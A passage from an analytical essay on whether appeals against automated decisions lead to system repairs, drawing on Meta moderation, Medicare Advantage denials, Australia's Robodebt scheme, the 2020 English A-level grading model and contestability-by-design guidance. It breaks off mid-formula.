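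A decision in the user's favour helps only if the platform acts on it. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre found for the photographer, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026. But the centre's decisions are not binding, and it seldom learns whether platforms have followed them. Of the more than 1,000 decisions it issued on the three campaign groups' cases, it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. We therefore don't know how many of the 1,714 disagreements led to corrections.

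### Denied treatment in Medicare Advantage

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans under contract with the US government. They require doctors to get approval before some treatments, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy, a procedure known as prior authorization. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by a health policy research organisation, analyses the figures that insurers must report. In 2024 they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed ones. The share of all denials that changed was therefore

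0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093

or about 9 per cent. That is roughly 380,000 denials, while nobody appealed the other 3.6 million.

As with the two lenders, the error rate cannot be inferred from the reversal rate. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9 to 98 per cent, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. Doctors probably appeal when they think they can win, so the true share is likely to be well below 80 per cent.

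Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires approval for far fewer services. In 2022 people appealed 1.5 per cent of its denials of certain medical equipment, and 64 per cent of those appeals succeeded. They appealed almost 20 per cent of denials for non-emergency ambulance trips, and 26 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Although ambulance appeals succeeded less often, they changed about 5 per cent of all ambulance denials, compared with about 1 per cent for equipment.

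KFF's second analysis, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (August 2026), gives a reversal rate of 67 per cent for Medicare Advantage in 2025. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 80.7 per cent because it covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers. KFF also weighted each insurer's rate by its number of members, because insurers did not have to disclose how many appeals they received.

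The weighting alone can make a large difference. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members, but one receives 900 appeals and reverses 90 per cent of the denials, while the other receives 100 and reverses 40 per cent. Counting all the appeals together gives a reversal rate of 85 per cent, but averaging by membership gives 65 per cent. Some Medicare Advantage insurers differ in a similar way. Centene reversed 95.5 per cent of appealed denials in 2024 and more than 90 per cent in 2025. Kaiser Permanente, where members appealed only 1.6 per cent of denials in 2024, reversed 51 per cent of those appealed that year and 40 per cent in 2025. Kaiser's drop may be real, although the 2025 figure again leaves out urgent requests.

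In the 2025 figures, insurers reversed 47 per cent of appealed denials in the privately managed part of Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason for the gap between these rates and Medicare Advantage's is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to consider the first appeal more carefully. If so, outside review can also improve internal review of cases that never reach the independent reviewer.

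### Reversals without reasons

To learn whether human review corrects software's mistakes, we would need to know who made the first decision, who made the second and why the outcome changed. The published figures answer only some of this:

| | First decision | Decision on appeal | Reason for reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Automatic for 81% of removals and 97% of account closures | Staff are involved, but perhaps not in every case | Not given |
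| Appeals Centre Europe | Automated share unknown | Staff judge the content if the platform supplies it | The platform misapplied its own rules; in default decisions, it did not supply the content |
| Medicare Advantage | Automated share unknown, though some insurers use AI | Made by the insurer; the figures do not show a person's role | A mistaken denial or missing documents, not counted separately |

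Facebook's figures come closest to measuring the correction of automated decisions, but even they do not report appeals against automatic and human removals separately.

The biggest gap in the data is why decisions were reversed. KFF points out that a successful appeal may mean the insurer should have approved the treatment at the start, or that the first request lacked a document the insurer needed. In the second case, the insurer may have applied a sensible rule correctly to an incomplete file. Missing documents can still be a sign of a systemic fault, such as unclear instructions that lead thousands of doctors to omit the same form. A count of reversals does not show whether they share a cause like this or result from thousands of unrelated mistakes.

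Appeals Centre Europe's cases are easier to classify. The centre checks whether the platform's decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including any exceptions, which it interprets with reference to human rights. When it disagrees with the platform after seeing the content, it has normally found that the platform misapplied a rule, which is a processing error. The Czech photo is a clear example. Someone whose post broke a badly drafted rule would probably lose unless the policy contained an exception, so many misfit cases would appear in the statistics as upheld decisions.

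None of the figures is specific to misfit cases like the nurse's. They show that appeals change outcomes for a great many people, but these people are a small minority of those who received an adverse decision, and nobody has checked how many of the new outcomes are right. Appeals can also be slow. A patient who wins one may already have waited for treatment, and Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a dispute.

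The same counts show very little about system feedback, because they record what happened to decisions, not to rules. In every year from 2019 to 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of the denials that people appealed. Insurers could have produced that rate either by repeating the same mistakes and correcting them one patient at a time, or by fixing each fault they found while new treatments and new rules produced others.

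Appeals could lead Meta to fix its automated tools. The company monitors how often users appeal against the tools' decisions and how often they win, and says that engineers "may investigate" abnormal results. It also audits random samples of decisions by software and staff, which could reveal mistakes that nobody contests. But the accuracy indicator it publishes is the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1 per cent for Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta acknowledges that it restores some content whose removal was not a mistake, and that some mistakes are never corrected.

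For Facebook posts, this share ranges from 6 per cent in Slovenian to 25 per cent in Maltese, and is 23 per cent in Italian. The Italian filters may be worse than the Slovenian ones, or Italian speakers may complain more often.

An insurer's published denial rate can rise even when it denies fewer requests. Some insurers have "gold card" programmes, which exempt doctors from prior authorization if the insurer nearly always approves their requests. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests a year and denies 8,000 of them. Half of the requests come from doctors who qualify for exemption, and these account for only 1,000 of the denials. Exempting those doctors eliminates the 1,000 denials, but the insurer now denies 7,000 of the remaining 50,000 requests, so its published denial rate rises from 8 to 14 per cent.

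## What happened to systems after individual reversals

Appeal counts do not show whether an organisation fixed anything after reviewers reversed its decisions. Finding out requires following particular systems over several years to learn how many decisions reviewers reversed, who saw the reversals, whether anyone had to respond to them, and what eventually changed the system.

The best-documented case is Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2020. It used an unlawful calculation to demand that hundreds of thousands of people repay welfare benefits. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations, five of them in its chapter on the tribunal that heard people's appeals.

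### How annual income became a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that they support people when they need it, but the tax office had only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the commission's account of how the scheme used these totals. Software compared the employer's figure with the income a person had reported while on benefits. If the two differed, the person received a letter instructing them to explain why online. If they did not reply, gave an explanation that the department rejected, or confirmed the employer's total, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period. If the average was too high for the benefit paid, the department demanded the difference plus a 10 per cent penalty.

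Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job. For the other 13 fortnights the student claims a benefit of $550 and correctly reports no income. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight. The employer reports $26,000 for the year, so the software assumes earnings of $1,000 in every fortnight and calculates an overpayment of

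13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $5,200

With the penalty, the department demands $5,720 from someone who owes nothing.

The fault in this example is in the averaging rule, which produces false debts for students, casual workers and anyone else with uneven earnings. The employer's total is correct, and the software works as its designers intended. In-house lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law.

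The department had used tax data before, but mainly to decide which cases to investigate. Each year staff picked about 20,000 files especially likely to contain an overpayment, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked their employers for details. Robodebt started with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years and made recipients responsible for disproving the debt. Some of the income dated back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), about 60 per cent of the people in the 2015 pilots did not respond to the department.

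### 431 rulings against the method

Someone who disputed a debt could ask another officer to review it and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, according to the royal commission findings set out in the judge Emilios Kyrou's speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024). The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* gives the same figures, although a minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* put the number of decisions questioning averaging at 424. On either count, the tribunal questioned averaging in nearly four out of five of these decisions. In some, it found only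 that averaging did not prove the debt in question, while in others it held that debts based on averaging were unlawful.

According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the scheme wrongly recovered money from 381,000 people. Even if each of the 545 decisions concerned a different person, the tribunal would have ruled on averaging for only about 0.14 per cent of them. But one well-reasoned ruling was enough to identify the fault, because the fault was in the formula and did not depend on anyone's circumstances.

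In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. It was the first of five such rulings he gave. Before deciding, he had required the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful.

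The department could have asked the tribunal's second tier to reconsider the case. Both sides have to appear there, and the tribunal usually publishes the result. The department's lawyers concluded that there were no grounds for a challenge. According to Kyrou, the department let this and every other adverse first-tier ruling stand, but kept using averaging because some tribunal members still accepted it. In May 2018 the internal recommendation was not to challenge one ruling, because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

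This strategy depended on secrecy. First-tier hearings were private, normally only the applicant attended, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. The next applicant therefore could not find Carney's reasoning, and a tribunal member hearing a similar case might not know about it. As a public litigant, the department had a duty to tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, but it did not.

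Department lawyers read the rulings to decide whether to appeal, but nobody told the department's secretary about them, though the law required the secretary to take relevant tribunal decisions into account. The New Daily reports that the manager of the appeals branch had not read the key 2017 ruling. She told the commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person, which doesn't seem impossible, although the staff had other work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the commission's more basic finding that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or considering how they might improve later decisions.

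### What ended the scheme

Public criticism led to changes in the scheme's procedure long before the formula changed. By early 2017, newspapers and welfare groups were attacking the scheme. The minister responsible, Alan Tudge, made the online system easier to use and required a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the commission accepted that he partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he also wanted to repair its public image and would not consider giving up averaging. The manual step could not fix the fault, because staff were still applying an unlawful rule.

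The public argument also focused on the wrong figure. The department said that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate. But the people in that 20 per cent had avoided a debt. The false debts were among the 80 per cent, so a count of successful explanations would miss them.

Other checks failed as well. The royal commission found that two departments had acted to deceive the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the royal commission and made findings against two of them, one for misleading the Ombudsman. Some people who had received debts died by suicide. The royal commission noted that these deaths may have led to internal reviews of the individual cases, but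 did not lead either department to review the scheme.

The courts had more effect. In early 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The department recalculated the debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The lawyers then brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded it, and the court declared her debt invalid. That month, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) puts the repayments at about $746 million and attributes the scheme's closure to the court ruling and the threat of the class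 action.

Masterton's case follows the pattern in which making exceptions costs an organisation less than fixing the system. The package that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, so the department could cancel the debts of a few hundred people who appealed and still expect large savings. A class action removed that advantage because it covered people who had never appealed. In a 2021 judgment on the settlement, the Federal Court observed that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing against them so that a court could settle the law.

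### The tribunal after Robodebt

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, and several of its rules are meant to prevent a repetition. It must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for policy. It can compel a department to take part in a hearing. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and to the Administrative Review Council, a revived advisory body. The president can also refer important cases to a senior panel whose decisions guide other members.

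Kyrou believes that with these rules the tribunal would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017. He admits that the department could have avoided a ruling from the senior panel by offering to settle, as it did with Masterton. But the president could still have reported the problem to ministers, and the tribunal would have had to publish any ruling as significant as Carney's.

Pay periods often do not match benefit fortnights, so officials have to decide which fortnight a payment belongs to. This problem, called income apportionment, is separate from Robodebt's averaging. In August 2024 the old tribunal used the case of Matthew Chaplin, a former youth allowance recipient, to settle the law, and held that the law did not permit the department's approach. In October the department said it was pausing most such cases, but would decide a case according to its own reading of the law if someone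 had a compelling reason to need an answer.

Kyrou, by now president of the new tribunal, reported this in *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024* (Kyrou, 2024). He asked the council to consider whether an agency should follow the tribunal's interpretation in later cases until it is overturned. The dispute was very different from Robodebt because the department had announced its position publicly and, according to Kyrou, acted in good faith. It also told people that they could appeal and that their debts might change. Chaplin had already taken his case to the Federal Court. The new rules had made the disagreement visible, but they did not require the department to adopt the tribunal's interpretation.

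In the Chaplin ruling, the tribunal rejected the department's rule without changing the amount the department was claiming, because Chaplin owed $806.16 under either interpretation. A count of reversals would therefore be a poor guide to the ruling. The broader figures are also hard to interpret. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* shows that the share of social security payment decisions changed at the tribunal's first tier rose from 26 per cent in 2022–23 to 49 per cent in 2023–24, when the tribunal made several rulings on apportionment. The rate nearly doubled mainly because the number of appeals fell from 7,433 to 4,741, while the number of changed decisions rose from 1,954 to 2,333.

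Progress outside the tribunal has been slower. The commission recommended that the government consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions without waiting for someone to appeal. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) shows that the government accepted the recommendation, but the work was still ongoing in November 2024.

### How agencies use the appeals they lose

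In 2024 the Ombudsman looked beyond Robodebt and investigated what agencies normally do with tribunal decisions. The investigation covered four agencies that accounted for 96 per cent of the tribunal's new cases: Services Australia, which pays benefits; the Department of Home Affairs, which decides on visas and citizenship; the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA); and Comcare, which runs a workers' compensation scheme. Investigators read internal documents and held 14 interviews, mostly with operational staff. Most of the original decisions were not automated, but an agency needs much the same procedures to learn from appeals either way.

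All four agencies shared lessons from the tribunal to some extent. Services Australia now has a branch that checks each decision for wider implications, and since 2023 it has been able to search outcomes by keyword. One division of Home Affairs reports twice a year on why the tribunal sent asylum and humanitarian cases back, and recommends changes to training and guidance. Comcare keeps a register of lessons learned, and its lawyers consider whether an adverse decision calls for a change to the scheme.

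Agencies often treated appeals as a matter for their legal teams, and the people who made the first decisions did not always hear about the results. At Services Australia, senior staff met regularly to discuss significant cases, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not tell from the records whether these discussions affected ordinary decisions. Agencies also rarely appealed against rulings they thought wrong, or brought test cases to settle the law. They usually carried out the ruling for the person concerned and took no further action.

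Settlements were an even larger gap in what the agencies examined. About three-quarters of Comcare's tribunal cases and of the NDIA's cases about disability support plans ended in a settlement, as did up to 81 per cent of Centrelink benefit cases at the tribunal's second tier. None of the agencies systematically analysed why. A settlement can give the person what they wanted without establishing whether the first decision was wrong, so an agency that studies only formal rulings misses most of the evidence about its decisions.

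The NDIA argued that its cases had little value as precedents because each depended on one person's disabilities and needs. It also said applicants often supplied new information after they appealed. These could well be misfit cases, or at least cases that the first decision-maker could not have decided correctly from the file. The Ombudsman accepted part of this argument, but pointed out that the same pattern could result from careless first decisions, weak internal reviews or letters that did not explain what evidence was needed.

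Appeals can reveal a fault in a procedure even when reviewers don't reverse the decision. In citizenship cases, a fair number of applicants withdrew their appeals once officials explained the refusal in more detail at a preliminary meeting. The original decisions may have been correct, but the letters evidently did not explain them well enough. The Ombudsman suggested giving every applicant the fuller explanation at the start.

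Several years of numerous and expensive tribunal cases prompted Comcare to adopt a litigation strategy in 2020. By June 2023, its open cases had fallen from 805 to 397, which Comcare credits to the strategy. But it pursued the reduction largely by settling cases earlier and clearing old ones, so the figures don't show that its first decisions improved.

Comcare also set rising targets for the share of cases with a "successful outcome". An agency could meet such a target by making better decisions, or by settling every case it expected to lose. The Ombudsman warned that targets can tempt staff to manipulate the measure.

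The US Board of Veterans' Appeals seems to have had a similar problem, although unlike Robodebt's managers, it did look for mistakes. Ames and colleagues trace the failure of its random quality checks partly to the board's main performance measure, an accuracy rate that it reported to Congress. Every error a checker recorded lowered the rate and made the people responsible for the programme look worse, so the board had a reason to define errors narrowly.

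### Appeals that did change a rule

Ordinary appeals have sometimes led to a correction for everyone. In Britain, assessors award points for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, under written criteria. In November 2016 the Upper Tribunal, whose published rulings bind the Department for Work and Pensions, held that people could score more points if severe psychological distress prevented them from following a journey. The government amended the regulations in March 2017 to deny them the extra points. The High Court struck down the amendment that December. In January 2018 the government accepted the ruling and announced a review of about 1.6 million claims.

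The fault was in the criteria, as Robodebt's was in its formula, and the British government was just as reluctant to back down. But it could not quietly ignore the ruling and keep applying its old reading to everyone else, so it had to change the law publicly, and opponents could then challenge the change in court. The review also benefited people who had never appealed.

When Meta's Oversight Board rules on a particular post, Meta must carry out the decision unless doing so would break the law. The board can also use the case to recommend changes to Meta's policies or software. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations within 60 days, but it may refuse them.

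One early case led Meta to change its automated tools. In October 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because some of the photographs showed nipples, although Meta's rules allowed such photographs for this purpose. Meta restored the post after the Oversight Board took up the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The board ruled anyway, and recommended that Meta improve how its software recognises text in images, since the post had carried a title about breast cancer. Meta later reported that in one month of 2023 its improved tools sent human reviewers thousands of posts that the software would previously have removed automatically.

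Meta had corrected the individual mistake before the ruling, just as the Australian department had cancelled Masterton's debt, but here the board could continue after the user had got the post back. Sending more posts to reviewers is a change to the system with a documented link to one appeal, though it does not prove that Meta now makes fewer mistakes.

Very few people can use this route, because the board chooses a small number of cases from a very large number of requests. The board also has to track what Meta does afterwards. It separates recommendations that it can confirm Meta has implemented, using published information, from those that Meta only says it has implemented or reports progress on. A single implementation rate that combined these categories would overstate how much the board can verify.

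Exceptions can also become rules without a court or an outside board, as Barbara Kiviat, Sara Greene and Hesu Yoon describe in a study of tenant screening. Suppose a landlord's software rejects anyone with a past eviction case, but managers keep accepting applicants who won theirs. If the landlord writes this exception into its criteria, the next such applicant will not need to ask for an exception. The new rule will still fit some applicants badly, such as a tenant who settled a case they would have won.

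### A system withdrawn without waiting for appeals

In 2020 England cancelled its school-leaving exams because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted a predicted grade for each A-level student and ranked the students in each subject. For most larger classes, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set how many of each grade a school received. The model relied heavily on the school's results in previous years, adjusted for current students' earlier attainment. It then assigned the grades in order of rank. An outstanding student at a school that had rarely had top grades could therefore receive a lower grade than their work justified.

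Individual review was little help to that student. Schools, not students, could appeal, mainly on the ground that someone had used the wrong data or made a procedural mistake. A student whose school's history did not fit them was a misfit case, in which the data and the procedure might both have been correct.

Students received their results on 13 August, and the model had lowered nearly 40 per cent of the teachers' grades. After four days of protests, the government replaced the calculated grades with the teachers' grades wherever the teachers' were higher. Appeals played almost no part in this change. Hundreds of thousands of students had received their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions, whereas people with a Robodebt letter could not easily tell how many others had received one.

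Withdrawing the model corrected grades for students who would never have appealed, but it also replaced many grades that may have been right. The share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and universities suddenly had to find places for many more qualified applicants.

The cases differ in who made the decisions and how much was at stake, but public knowledge made a large difference in each:

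| | Successful challenges | Who could see them | Duty to respond | What changed the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 431 first-tier rulings against averaging | The applicant, the tribunal and department staff | The secretary had to consider relevant rulings, but nobody enforced this | Court proceedings and a class action |
| British disability benefit | A binding tribunal ruling | Anyone | The department had to follow the ruling or get the law changed | That ruling and a later court judgment |
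| Instagram's cancer post | One | Anyone | Meta had to answer the recommendation | The board's recommendation |
| English A-levels | Not needed | Everyone could see the original grades | None arising from appeals | Public protest |

The number of reversals explains very little about whether a system changed. Robodebt had hundreds and continued for years, while a single Instagram post led to new software. The Uber drivers' joint complaint is consistent with this, since it went to a regulator that could investigate and fine the company. Publicity alone was not enough. Robodebt was notorious by early 2017, but the government kept averaging incomes until it faced a court case.

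### Repairs that leave no public record

These cases are not a fair sample, because governments set up public inquiries after failures. The Robodebt inquiry heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. An agency that loses three appeals, finds a faulty formula and corrects it the following month does not face a public inquiry, and it may prefer not to disclose the error.

Studying only scandals could greatly distort the evidence. Suppose appeals reveal a fault at 1,000 organisations, of which 900 repair it quietly and 100 do nothing. If ten of those 100 end in a public scandal, someone who studied only the scandals would conclude that appeals never lead to repairs, although 90% did. The true figure could just as easily be 10%, since most organisations that ignore a fault also avoid an inquiry.

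Most of the records that could show whether a reversal led to a change in the system are internal. Services Australia does not publish how many people request an internal review, or how many succeed. Comcare circulates its register of lessons among its own staff. When an organisation publicises a repair, as Meta did, it chooses an example that reflects well on it. Researchers could get better evidence by selecting organisations at random, tracing a sample of their reversed decisions and comparing them with later changes to the rule or software. They would need the change logs and the reasons for each reversal, which an organisation is most likely to withhold if it has not fixed the fault.

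## Contestability by design

Contestability by design means building a system from the start so that people can understand, challenge and correct its decisions. Some versions would also produce the records researchers need to link an overturned decision to a later repair of the system, while others amount to little more than a good appeals procedure.

### From appeals to contestable systems

In a 2017 workshop paper that Lyons and colleagues describe, Kristen Vaccaro and Karrie Karahalios looked at how people already seek review in the courts, credit scoring and insurance. They argued that understanding a decision is necessary but not enough, because the person affected also needs a working appeals procedure for contesting it.

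Tad Hirsch and colleagues approached contestability through a system that scored psychotherapists on how they had conducted a session, so the therapist was both the expert user and the person judged. They worried that someone might use the score as "a blunt assessment tool". They proposed four remedies, which Lyons, Velloso and Miller summarise in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021): testing the model to make it more accurate, explaining its scores so that therapists can trace them, training the therapists, and monitoring the system for recurring faults. A therapist could use the explanations to dispute a particular score. Monitoring covers the whole system and does not depend on anyone objecting.

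Lyons and colleagues distinguish "designing for contestability", which serves experts, from their own approach, "designing for contestation", which serves the person affected. The nurse needs their approach. A screen that lets experts explore the lender's model would not help her, although it might help her reviewer.

In 2019 the legal scholar Marco Almada argued that Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires controllers to plan for challenges when they build a system, and that adding an appeals desk later isn't enough. In his view, the people affected and third parties must at least be able to obtain human intervention. He also wanted a representative group of them to take part in the design, so that developers would find problems early and fewer people would need to complain. For example, a lender that held a workshop with people who had recently moved back from abroad could learn that it was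 missing their foreign records before it refused anyone. Article 22 doesn't mention design, however, so the duty rests on Almada's interpretation, and he didn't test whether such workshops work.

In *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, Sarra (2020) accepts the design duty but argues that contesting a decision is more than obtaining human intervention. Suppose the lender used a second automated system to answer the nurse's challenge. Her letter would contain new personal data, and the answer would be a new automated decision, which might be lawful if she had consented to it. She could contest that answer too and get a third automated decision. She could end this cycle by asking for a human, but the lender might then say that the decision was no longer solely automated, so she had lost her right to contest it.

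To avoid this, Sarra treats the safeguards in Article 22(3) as steps that build on one another, with the right to contest at the top. The word "contest" comes from *litis contestatio*, the stage of a Roman lawsuit when the parties fixed, before witnesses, what the dispute was about. In Sarra's view, the controller must therefore build a small dispute procedure in which the person can be heard, present evidence and receive a reasoned judgment from an impartial person. An employee who only checks that the software worked has intervened without hearing a challenge. If that employee confirms the refusal, Sarra would still let the nurse contest it, because the outcome is still the one the software produced.

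Sarra's procedure starts with a decision about one person, but that person can also challenge the lender's reasons for automating at all. A neutral judge is probably the hardest part to provide, since the reviewer works for the lender.

### What people wanted to contest

*Conceptualising Contestability* analyses 65 submissions from companies, universities, public bodies and others on ethical principles for AI that the Australian government proposed in 2019. Most treated contestability as an appeal after the decision, much like an appeal against a human decision. Few considered building it into the software.

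The submissions disagreed about what people should be able to challenge. The government had proposed letting them challenge the "use or output of the algorithm". Some respondents wanted to add the training data, the decision rules, the role of staff and the effects on whole groups. Submissions also proposed allowing class actions and letting advocacy groups act for people who couldn't contest a decision themselves. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner went furthest and suggested a right to challenge for people whom an algorithm might affect in future. With that right, a nurse still working abroad could challenge the lender's rule before she applied. Most submissions came from universities and private companies, so they are weak evidence of what people like her want.

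In their paper on administrative law, Lyons and colleagues turn the features of Australian government appeals into questions for designers. Good practice in Australia is to warn people of a likely adverse decision and let them respond before it is final, which would have helped the nurse a great deal. The lender could have written, "We hold no recent credit record for you. Do you have one from another country?" Another feature is a statement of reasons that sets out the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasoning. The researchers compiled the list informally, from the lead author's legal experience and some brainstorming, and present it as a draft.

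Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban's *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) classifies contestation laws by whether they prescribe the procedure in detail or leave it to the organisation, and by whether they grant only a procedure or also a substantive right on which a challenge can succeed. Article 22(3) leaves the procedure open and does not specify when a challenge should succeed. American law on credit card bills prescribes both procedure and substance, setting deadlines for the customer and the card company and defining a billing error. A similar law for automated lending might require the lender to answer within 30 days and to consider any verified repayment record. Kaminski and Urban propose the right for individuals affected by particular decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems.

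*Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, combines much of this work into a framework covering a system's whole life. It lists five features to build: safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people or outsiders scrutinise the system. It also lists six practices for the organisation, including quality checks before and after launch, outside oversight, and development methods that bring disagreements into the open. A journalist or a tenants' union could therefore contest the system without having received a decision from it. Because the framework is a synthesis of earlier literature, it shows what researchers have proposed but doesn't establish which features matter most.

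### What regulators now advise

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. According to the AP's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the guidance covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. The March consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), had the same four parts and is a good guide to what the authority wants.

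In its part on people, the draft recommends letting assessors, the staff who check the software's output, consider facts the software lacks. For example, software may misread an empty address field as suspicious when the person's address is protected. An empty credit file after eight years abroad poses much the same problem. On technology, the draft warns that a red risk score can suggest fraud before the assessor has read anything. It suggests mixing randomly chosen cases with those the software selected, so that assessors can't blindly trust the selection.

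Under process, the AP considers time, workload and authority. In its example, a manager receives an automatic alert about a poor performer and sees at once that the software has linked it to the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to change anything in the system. The part on governance comes closest to system feedback. It recommends that organisations count complaints, objections and requests for human intervention, and be able to adjust the algorithm after feedback from assessors. They can also plant wrong outputs to see whether assessors notice. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) confirms that the final version includes monitoring override rates.

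However, the AP wrote this advice mainly for staff who take part before a decision is made, and whose involvement keeps the decision outside Article 22. According to the draft, the advice is also relevant to reviews after a decision, but was not written for them. The AP's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that some respondents asked about such reviews, but the final guidance still focuses on the earlier stage. An organisation that wants to set up reviews on request therefore has to adapt advice about oversight before the decision.

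In April 2026, the AP published a 31-page draft on explaining automated decisions, described in PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). The draft distinguishes general explanations of the process from specific ones. A general explanation would tell the nurse that the lender considers only domestic records, and a specific one would tell her that her own empty file lowered her score. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) reports that the AP wants explanations to help people check their data and challenge the decision. The consultation closed on 26 May, and the AP planned to publish the final text later in the year, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

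In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that organisations use appeals, surveys and anonymous reports to collect feedback from the people affected, and use it to look for blind spots and patterns of harm to particular groups. Organisations should then tell people what changed as a result. When a mistake comes to light, the EDPS recommends analysing its causes instead of looking for an employee to blame.

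In May 2026 the EDPS turned this advice into a self-assessment for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It includes accessible appeals, a record and analysis of every override, and the use of feedback in retraining or updating the model. It also includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets staff halt the whole system without fear of punishment if they suspect a systemic problem. An underwriter who had seen several good applicants with empty files could then suspend automatic refusals of that kind until somebody examined the rule.

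The EDPS adds that a system that often needs human intervention to work properly should not be used until its owner has fixed it. Repeated justified reversals are therefore a reason to question the software. But the checklist is not a test of legal compliance, and an institution breaks no rule by leaving every box empty.

### The nurse's refusal from notice to repair

These proposals can be combined into one process for the lender:

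| Step | What happens in the nurse's case | What it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and specific reasons | The lender tells her that software refused her because her domestic file has no recent entries, and that it did not consider foreign records | Individual correction |
| Ground of challenge | She can choose "a fact is wrong", "a relevant fact is missing" or "the rule is unfair"; she picks the second and sends her foreign record | Both |
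| Review | An underwriter has 30 minutes for the file and may approve a loan below the cut-off | Individual correction |
| Reasoned outcome | The underwriter approves the loan and explains which evidence mattered | Mainly individual correction |
| Coded cause | The underwriter records "missing input: foreign credit record" | System feedback |
| Pooled analysis | Each month an analyst counts the reviewed cases by cause | System feedback |
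| Threshold for an inquiry | After five reversals with the same code, the team that owns the model must investigate and reply in writing | System feedback |
| Check on similar past cases | Developers search for refused applicants with an empty file and a recent address abroad | Both, for people who never appealed |

The first four steps would have been enough to get the nurse her car. The lender's original reason, "insufficient credit history", was accurate, but it didn't tell her that a foreign record might help. Half an hour with the file also wouldn't be much use if the underwriter had to refer every exception to a manager who always refused.

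The code for the cause should record the missing fact and leave the diagnosis to the analyst, because one file doesn't show how common a problem is. The lender should also code refusals that the reviewer upholds. If another applicant's foreign record turns out to be poor, the refusal stands, but the model still lacked the same input.

The threshold determines how many people suffer from a fault before anyone investigates. Let k be the number of reversals that opens an inquiry and a₁ the share of wrongly refused people who appeal. Reviewers spot the mistake in a share d of those appeals, and give the right code in a share c of the resulting reversals. On average, the number of people the fault has wrongly refused by the time the inquiry opens is

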